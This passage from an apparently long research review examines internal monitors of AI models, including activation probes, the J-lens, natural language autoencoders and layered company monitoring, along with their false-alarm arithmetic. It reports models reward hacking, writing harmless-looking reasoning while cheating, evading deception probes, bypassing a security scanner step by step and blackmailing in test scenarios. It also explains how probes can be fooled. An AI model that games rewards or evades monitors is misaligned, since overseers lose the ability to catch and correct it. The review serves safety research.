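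Part of the gain may also come from better training labels. The researchers trained the probe on existing conversations, which they put into a fixed template and used with their original labels, but trained the trajectory classifier on the seven models' own behaviour. When they trained the ordinary probe on the models' own responses instead, its AUROC on WildGuard averaged 0.960, against 0.964 for the trajectory classifier. A developer could therefore get almost the whole improvement on familiar data without using a trajectory.

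The most important cases here are those where the chain and the answer disagree. In those cases, the last reading and the trajectory each caught roughly 40 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The trajectory did better in six of eight comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 21.7-point gain therefore comes from the full set of cases, in most of which the chain matches the answer.

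Catching 40 per cent of these cases is still eight times what a monitor would catch by flagging 5 per cent of conversations at random. Whether this counts as finding hidden reasoning depends on the cases. In one, a user asked for ideas for prank calls. The model wrote in its chain that the ideas should be harmless, then suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker in an emergency. In another, the model planned to write realistic examples of bullying messages for research without causing harm, but wrote harmful ones. In both cases, the model planned something acceptable and carried it out badly, rather than hiding a harmful plan. A careful reader who saw both the request and the chain might have expected a harmful answer.

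When the researchers used the method to predict harm, accuracy improved as the model wrote more of the chain, and the most useful features described where the trajectory settled. They also used it to predict wrong answers in mathematics, where accuracy came close to its peak after the first 5 per cent of the chain and the most useful features described how much the reading fluctuated. This early signal resembles David's result after four tokens, and the difficulty of the question could explain much of that result.

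### Monitors for reward hacking

Agents are harder to monitor internally because one run can contain hundreds of actions and the harm may lie in how the agent got its result. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire ran three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. In typical cases, the model reasoned about the hidden tests that would grade it, or copied a remembered solution word for word after being told to solve the problem itself.

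To find an internal signal, the researchers wrote simple synthetic examples of hacking and honest code and computed the direction between the average hidden states for each. They then searched internet text for the passages that most activate this direction. One described how manufacturers can design computers to do well on a speed test without being fast in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that hid information in its output to recover later. Neither passage resembles the synthetic code, so the direction represents something broader than a programming habit.

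However, both passages openly describe gaming a measure, so they show only that the direction responds to the topic of cheating, not that it detects the act. An agent that writes "hard-coding the expected outputs would be cheating, so I'll fix the function" is also processing that topic, even though it doesn't cheat. To separate the two, researchers need to test whether the probe gives lower scores to honest runs in which the model considers a hack and rejects it than to runs in which the model goes ahead.

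Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that language models reading the chain of thought miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. The high rate of hacking makes this comparison hard to interpret. When 96 per cent of runs contain a hack, a monitor that flags every run is right 96 per cent of the time and catches every hack that a text monitor misses. A good probe differs from such a monitor in its false-alarm rate, which is measured on the honest runs. Only 40 of 1,000 runs would be honest, so each false alarm would change that rate by 2.5 percentage points.

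It is easier to argue that probes cost less to run. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic recently had to go through 481 million transcripts to investigate cybersecurity incidents. If each transcript had only 2,000 tokens, a second language model would have to read nearly a trillion tokens. A linear probe can cost several orders of magnitude less per transcript than a frontier model acting as judge. A probe can therefore be worth running as a filter even if it finds nothing beyond what the text shows. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

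A monitor that needs little compute can also check a run in progress, which lets developers respond before it ends. Goodfire suggests pausing runs when a hack is under way and using the alarms to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* describes a monitor built to detect reward hacking during a run. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into a few active features, and applies a linear classifier to those features at every token. In the fine-tuned models tested, signs of reward hacking often appeared early and persisted through the reasoning.

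A monitor used during training must keep working as the model changes. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) prepared one on an early version of a coding model, without any model-written examples of hacking. The method compresses the path of the hidden states into a few variables and learns how they change over time. Reinforcement learning then made hacking more common in a later version of the model. The unchanged monitor detected the hacking and located it in the output. Its variables also showed a shift from solving the problem to reasoning about an exploit and then implementing it.

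This is a better test than new problems for the same model, because the behaviour grew after Qu had finished building the monitor. It shows that an internal monitor can still work after the model has been trained further. But the sequence also shows that the hacking was visible in the text, since a text monitor has two chances to catch a model that reasons about an exploit and then writes it. The result does not show whether an internal monitor would find a hack that the model never discussed.

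### When the written reasoning looks harmless

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* tested that case more directly, using open models that had learned during training to write reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor while they continued to hack their tasks. The text monitor no longer recognised the hacks, but linear probes on the hidden states of the same reasoning still caught a large share of them.

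Recall is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a probe that flags everything has perfect recall. One of the study's two tasks consists of basic programming problems that the model can solve honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, the model can earn a reward only by hacking, so a probe can do well on rewarded runs by recognising the task. The programming problems are the better test, because a probe that separates honest attempts from hacks on the same problem must be detecting something about the attempt.

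A monitor that the model has learned to evade is also a weaker baseline than a text classifier trained on the new, harmless-looking chains. The model's wording may have acquired new patterns that a different monitor could detect. The probes could have learned these patterns from their labelled examples, because hidden states encode the wording as well as the plan. Training a text classifier on the same labels would show how much of the probes' recall comes from the wording.

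The study also found that, with hacking, the hidden states during the reasoning no longer matched those during the answer as they had before. A probe trained on one part of the output may therefore fail on the other, so a developer would want readings from both.

These results seem to conflict with those for the sandbagging probe, which fell to 0.51 when the text revealed nothing. One possible reason is that the behaviours require different amounts of work. To hack a programming test, a model has to find a weakness and write code that exploits it, and that work has to leave some trace in the hidden states. A model trained to give worse answers may do so automatically, with no separate step for a probe to detect. The probes were also trained differently. A probe trained on examples in which the text announced the behaviour may have learned to detect the announcement instead of the behaviour,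 which can't happen with silent examples. Until researchers test the same behaviour under both kinds of training, developers shouldn't assume that a probe will keep working when the text becomes uninformative.

### What the J-lens turned up in audits

Unlike all the monitors above, the J-lens doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. *Verbalizable Representations* used it in safety tests of Claude, including the blackmail scenario described earlier. The readouts included "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" even where Claude's output expressed nothing of the kind. They also included "fake" and "fictional", the kind of words targeted in the ablation of test awareness discussed above.

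The lens also showed that Claude had recognised a prompt injection, which is text planted by an attacker to give the model instructions, when it read suspicious search results. A word in the readout can suggest this explanation for Claude's behaviour to an investigator who might not have thought of it, which can save a lot of searching. The investigator can then confirm it by reading the search results.

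The researchers next examined two models with aims implanted by training. One had learned to appease the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and its readouts contained "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readouts contained "secretly" and "trick". In both cases, the words point to an aim that someone reading a single answer could easily miss.

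These two audits are probably easier than real ones. An outside reviewer of the paper points out that training a model on one narrow aim can make the related concepts active almost all the time. An aim that arises by accident might appear only rarely. The researchers also knew the aims, so they could recognise "bias" as the important word in a long list. An investigator who didn't know them would have no obvious reason to pick it out from dozens of other words.

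Most of the words that suggest unsafe reasoning also have innocent uses. The same paper reports that "fictional" appears when Claude plays a character other than itself, whether or not anyone is testing it. "Secretly" and "trick" could come up in a detective story or an explanation of a card game. Before treating a word as a warning sign, a developer would need to know how often it appears in harmless conversations of the same kind. Word lists also work better for some problems than others. In the Anthropic researchers' tests, an automated auditor did somewhat better overall with the lens than with sparse autoencoders, but much worse at identifying reward hacking, which may be because the word "reward" is too ambiguous.

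In the independent test on a Qwen model, the lens beat word counts at detecting silently followed hints, but by less than the preset margin. The tester also checked for false positives by giving the detector versions of the questions without the hint, labelled as if they had contained one. A sound detector should score 0.5 on these. The lens scored 0.591, which the tester counted as chance, but the 95 per cent interval of 0.532 to 0.659 excludes 0.5. The lens didn't show a strong false signal of concealment, though it may have picked up a weak one from some other difference between the questions.

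Removing the chain of thought lowered the lens's score from 0.746 to 0.620. Removing random stretches of the same length instead lowered it to 0.59, so the drop seems to come from having less text rather than from losing the chain in particular. This fits the idea that the lens detects more than the written reasoning reveals, but a score of 0.620 is far too low for the lens to serve as an alarm.

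### Descriptions in sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a hidden state in sentences, which can express the relations between concepts that a word list leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how they work, using three copies of the same model:

1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers save a hidden state h.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives h and writes a description of it.
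3. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a hidden state ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser and the reconstructor for making ĥ as similar as possible to h.

The target model stays fixed throughout. The method scores each description by how much of the hidden state the reconstructor can recover from it, so no one has to supply correct descriptions.

Anthropic used NLAs to check whether Claude suspects that it is being tested without saying so. In the blackmail scenario, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had written nothing like it. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16 per cent of the time. The figure was 26 per cent of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark,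 and below 1 per cent in real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

The low rate in real conversations shows that NLAs don't attribute suspicion to Claude indiscriminately, but it doesn't quite show that Claude suspects a test in the other cases. The hidden states for a benchmark problem will contain the features that make it look like a benchmark problem. The verbaliser is itself a copy of Claude, so it could recognise those features and add the conclusion that this is a test, even if the target model had not drawn it. Swapping or removing the supposed belief and observing how Claude's behaviour changes would help to separate these possibilities, subject to the controls that any such intervention needs.

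NLAs also outperformed other interpretability tools in an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor had to find the motivation without seeing the training data that had implanted it. The auditor failed in most attempts, but it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of them with NLAs, compared with less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools.

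The greatest danger is that a description is wrong. In one of Anthropic's examples, the NLA referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) state in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable.

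Training can reward the verbaliser and reconstructor for a false statement if its words work as a code between them. Suppose the verbaliser mentions a jacket whenever a hidden state contains a certain pattern connected with first-person stories. The reconstructor can learn that "jacket" stands for this pattern and restore it accurately. In practice, the descriptions did become more informative during training, increasingly mentioning things that the context implied, such as a user's occupation. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the description is true.

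If a description invents a jacket, a reader can catch the error by searching the text. But a safety monitor needs statements such as "the model is planning to avoid detection", which can't be checked that way. For instance, when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the NLA indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid being caught. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. In the independent test on the Qwen model, some verbalisers trained for the purpose gave the same output every time on data unlike their training data.

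NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token. Each description is hundreds of tokens long, and at 300 tokens each, describing one layer of a 5,000-token chain would mean generating 1.5 million tokens. The method is therefore better suited to investigating selected moments than to continuous monitoring.

Researchers can limit invention by replacing descriptions with example texts, which they can test. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write texts that produce a given direction in the hidden states. To check a text, researchers run it through the original model and measure the cosine similarity between the resulting hidden state and the direction. If the similarity is low, they can discard the text.

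With Qwen3.6-27B, these examples matched new hidden states better than an NLA's descriptions did. They were about as useful as the descriptions for identifying the concept behind a steering vector, and they activated 89 per cent of the sparse-autoencoder features Feng tested. Someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. If the texts for one direction are a spy's report, a surprise party and a sealed bid, the direction might represent concealment, or only information that some people have and others don't. A high cosine similarity doesn't show which interpretation is right.

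## How far can a developer rely on an internal monitor?

Developers already use internal monitors, mostly as inexpensive filters in front of slower checks. In October 2026, OpenAI described the system that monitors its models when they run inside the company. It has four automated layers:

- activation probes (layer 0)
- a model-based reviewer (layer 1)
- an investigative agent (layer 2)
- an automated investigation (layer 3)

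People then respond to what the layers flag, ideally before an incident gets worse. The probes run first because they cost least, and they are the only layer that reads hidden states. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running that model, while a probe adds almost nothing. Combining a probe with a language-model classifier can reduce both errors and cost. But that result comes from work on misuse, where a user asks for something harmful and the request appears in the text. If a model misbehaves without such a request, a probe may have less to detect.

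OpenAI evaluates its monitoring layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. It has reported that its monitoring flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after the later filters.

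Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned towards monitoring, after years of mainly trying to break models down into components that people could understand. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

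One reason for the change is that text has become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The other reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to act, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the update, Anthropic doesn't yet consider these internal methods reliable enough to be the main defence, but finds they can catch problems a text monitor might miss.

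### When one chain in ten thousand is unsafe

Suppose a developer runs a million chains, of which 100 are unsafe. A probe catches 90 per cent of the unsafe chains and falsely flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A second reviewer then checks everything the probe flagged, keeping 95 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones:

| Stage | Unsafe chains flagged | Harmless chains flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
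|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe and second reviewer | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The general formula, for an unsafe share u, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, is

share correct = uc / (uc + (1 − u)f)

With u = 0.0001, harmless chains are so much more common than unsafe ones that false alarms on just 1 per cent of them far outnumber the true alarms. Standard scores can hide this. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, uses a score that multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of good cases it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 0.25. The probe in the example would score 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, even though more than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

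If the probe could stop chains by itself, it would stop 111 harmless ones for every unsafe one. That is worthwhile only if an unsafe chain does, on average, more than 111 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. After the second stage, the ratio is about 1.2 to 1, so automatic stopping is much easier to justify. If flagged chains are sent for review instead, the limit is how many the reviewers can handle. A small team could read the 186 chains flagged after the second stage, but probably not the 10,089 flagged by the probe alone.

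The investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face gives a rough idea of what reviewing alarms would cost. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had left behind, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, reviewing all the probe's alarms would cost about $3 million, and reviewing only those left after the second stage about $57,000. Most chains would cost less to review because they are far shorter than METR's transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens.

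The second stage may not work as well as the example assumes. The only harmless chains it reviews are those the probe wrongly flagged, and these probably look more suspicious than average. If the second stage also flagged 10 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, about 1,000 false alarms would remain and only 8 per cent of the alarms would be correct. A developer therefore has to measure the second stage's error rate on the probe's false alarms, since a rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too low.

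As with early exit, repeated checks add to the errors. If the probe checks a chain at 20 paragraph breaks, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, which is about 180,000 chains in a million. Neighbouring readings tend to be similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the developer still needs to set the threshold using whole chains of realistic length.

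Misses are harder to count than false alarms. In the example, the probe misses ten unsafe chains, which are among the nearly 990,000 it doesn't flag. An auditor who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. Auditing ordinary traffic therefore can't establish the catch rate. Developers have to estimate it from past incidents and staged attacks, which may be easier to detect than the next real attack.

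### What to do after an alarm

A developer who receives an alarm can stop the chain, ask the model to write out its steps, steer its hidden states, or pass the case to a person. Researchers have tried related interventions on long chains, but mostly to save tokens or raise accuracy:

| Response | What has been tried on long chains | Use after a safety alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the chain | Early exit on competition mathematics and science questions | Pausing is a proposal |
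| Ask for written steps | Comparisons of shorter and longer chains | Proposal |
| Steer | Changing the length of reasoning | Proposal |
| Escalate to a person | Investigation of very long agent transcripts | In use |

Forcing a model to stop reasoning is unreliable, since some models go on reasoning in the answer. Blocking an agent's next action is simpler, because the software that carries out the agent's commands can refuse them whatever the model writes. Goodfire has proposed pausing runs and is still researching how well that would work.

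A pause is much less disruptive than a permanent stop. If the second reviewer needed one minute per case, the 10,089 alarms in the example would cause about 168 hours of delay in total, and nearly all of the harmless chains could then continue. A developer could therefore accept many more false alarms from a probe that pauses chains than from one that cancels them. But even a short pause could do damage if an agent is in the middle of a delicate operation, such as moving a database.

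A monitor's reliability also depends on how much of the run it considers. OpenAI describes a long-running model that got around a security scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself. The model said in its reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner, so detecting this didn't require access to hidden states. OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions. A probe that scores each token separately could have the same weakness as a monitor that approves each action separately. Chrabąszcz and colleagues address part of this problem with trajectory features, but they tested these on single answers, not on agents that work for days.

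Asking the model to write out its steps would turn some unwritten reasoning into text that a reviewer could check. *Monitoring Monitorability* supports this indirectly. It found that when models used more reasoning effort, their chains became longer and monitors generally caught misbehaviour more accurately. But those models wrote at length from the start, and a model asked only after an alarm may give a plausible explanation that differs from what it computed. Researchers could test this by saving J-lens readouts before the request and checking whether their intermediate results appear in the model's explanation. Agreement would support the explanation, although the lens can miss steps too.

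A more basic problem with steering is that pushing the hidden state against the probe's weights lowers the reading whether or not the model has given up its plan, so the developer can't use the same probe to check the result. Strong steering can also damage a model's reasoning, as it did in Sheng and colleagues' experiments, and may change its behavior in unexpected ways. For example, removing the J-lens directions for "fake" and "fictional" made blackmail more common. A developer would need evidence from the model's actions before letting a steered agent continue.

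Escalating to a person is the best established of these responses, but the person usually needs help from AI. Hall and Thompson report that METR had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. They also report that METR used agents for much of its analysis and described them as often unreliable. The agents' errors matter most at this stage because the reviewer may use an AI-written summary to decide whether to read the original transcript.

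### Behaviour the monitor can't read

The J-lens is likely to miss behaviour that has become automatic. If training has made a model leave out a security check whenever it writes a certain kind of program, the model may do so without representing "vulnerability" or "secretly" anywhere the lens can find. A plan to exploit an unfamiliar system would be easier to detect, because the model would have to combine information in a new way. A supervised probe isn't confined to the J-space, so it might detect the automatic behaviour, but the developer would first need labelled examples of it.

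A harmful plan may also have no single-word name. A readout containing "audit", "wait" and "delete" could come from a plan to delete evidence before an audit or from a policy of keeping records until the audit is over. Natural language autoencoders can express the difference, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The autoencoders' descriptions sometimes include made-up details, so they need independent checks.

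The lens sometimes misses even concepts that have a single-word name. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the problem to the J-lens averaging its Jacobians with equal weight on every token position, although some positions contribute mostly noise. Their J++ lens sorts the hidden states at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. A concept may therefore be present in the hidden state even when its word is missing from an ordinary J-lens readout. The new lens still applies one matrix per layer and scores single tokens, so it doesn't help with plans that take a sentence to express.

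New models and tasks cause further misses. A probe's weights fit the hidden states of one model, so a developer usually has to train a new probe for a new model. Even with the same model, a new kind of conversation can make the readings wrong, as it did for the Gemma probe that ranked harmless cases above harmful ones. The developer would notice if the false-alarm rate tripled, because the reviewers would have 30,000 cases to read. But a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 30 per cent would go unnoticed in the daily statistics, because it would remove only 60 of about 10,000 alarms.

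This uncertainty is greatest for long agent runs. Henry quotes a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing methods struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. Nobody seems to have read hidden states during or after the Hugging Face incident. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either. The incident, the most prominent recent failure of control over AI agents, therefore provides no direct test of an internal monitor.

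### Can a model hide from a probe?

A model might also change its hidden states to avoid detection. Earlier work on Claude found that while a model copies an unrelated sentence, it represents a word more strongly if told to think about that word than if told not to. In July 2026, a replication found the same ability in open models from three families, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. The researchers suspect that the instruction simply marks certain tokens as worth attending to, which would not require a model to understand its own hidden states.

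This control is incomplete. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that the word "damn" appears in the J-lens readout when Claude fails to suppress a thought it was told not to have. In the replication, researchers told two models to do badly on dangerous questions and hide it. In some runs, they also told the models to lower the reading of a deception probe. The models kept answering badly, but the added instruction didn't make the probe less accurate.

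The result is reassuring about models that receive such an instruction without practice. It is weaker evidence about a model that has had thousands of attempts to learn what sets off the monitor, and training that penalises the monitor's alarms provides those attempts.

Suppose a hidden state is (3, 2) and a probe reads only the first number, while later layers use the second to carry out a deceptive plan. Training that penalises the probe's reading can change the state to (0, 2), which lowers the reading from 3 to 0 without changing the plan. This is a realistic concern because, as Fadnavis and colleagues' work on dates shows, a probe can read accurately from directions that the model hardly depends on.

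Researchers who trained models against deception probes in a realistic coding environment found two forms of evasion. Some models changed their internal representations so that the probe no longer detected the deception. Others wrote deceptive text with a justification that got past it. A strong penalty for departing from the original model could prevent both when combined with a penalty for setting off the probe. In outline, the training maximised

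task reward − λ × probe reading − β × distance from the original model

where λ and β set the strength of the two penalties, and the distance measures how much the model's token probabilities have changed. The second penalty makes it costly to reorganise the model just to avoid detection. It also limits what the model can learn from the task, so a developer can't raise β without some loss.

Using the monitor in training therefore risks evasion but does not make it inevitable. Keeping the monitor's score out of the reward reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms may still be selecting for evasion. One safeguard is to keep a second monitor out of both training and selection, and check whether it still agrees with the first.

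Ordinary training on text can change internal readings too. In a method called counterfactual reflection training, the Anthropic researchers who developed the J-lens taught a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, which suggests that they influenced its behaviour. The words alone would have been poor evidence of this, because a model could learn to talk about honesty without becoming more honest.

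### A second source of evidence

The best argument for internal monitors is that they can fail for different reasons from text monitors. A model that leaves an incriminating step out of its chain of thought may still need to compute it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor might share the faults of the model it checks, or even cooperate with it. A linear probe avoids this problem because it is a fixed weighted sum and can't choose to ignore evidence.

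But the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm that investigators have confirmed. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda's view that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". In the earlier example, if the probe catches 90 per cent of unsafe chains, the chance that a chain is unsafe falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 99,000 when the probe raises no alarm. But if it catches only 1 per cent of some new kind of misbehaviour, the same as its false-alarm rate, the absence of an alarm doesn't change the chance at all. The developer can't tell which case applies without examples of the new behaviour.

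Monitoring the chain of thought has limits too. Korbak and colleagues recommend using it alongside other safety methods because it misses some misbehaviour and may become less effective. OpenAI takes a similar view of monitoring in general. In Astra's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the company describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm from misalignment in large public deployments and writes that "There is no substitute for this." Monitoring mainly gives the company a better view of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also includes sandboxes and safeguards that block actions, which can limit the damage when a monitor misses something.

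Monitoring is only one of three sources of evidence about alignment that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes. The others are audits, which try to provoke bad behaviour, and fixed sets of tests. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, whereas monitoring covers its ordinary work. But audits can create rare situations that ordinary work might not produce for months.

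To rely on any monitor, a developer has to show more than a high AUROC. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims. These include claims that the monitors run wherever the company uses its models, would detect a model operating outside the company's control, and are themselves trustworthy. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

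The coverage claim can matter as much as the quality of the probe. If the two-stage system in the example caught 86 per cent of unsafe chains but ran on only 80 per cent of the company's traffic, it would catch about 68 per cent overall, assuming unsafe chains were equally common everywhere. They might well be more common in unmonitored traffic, such as experimental runs of new models. OpenAI's text monitor was switched off during the Hugging Face incident, so coverage was zero.
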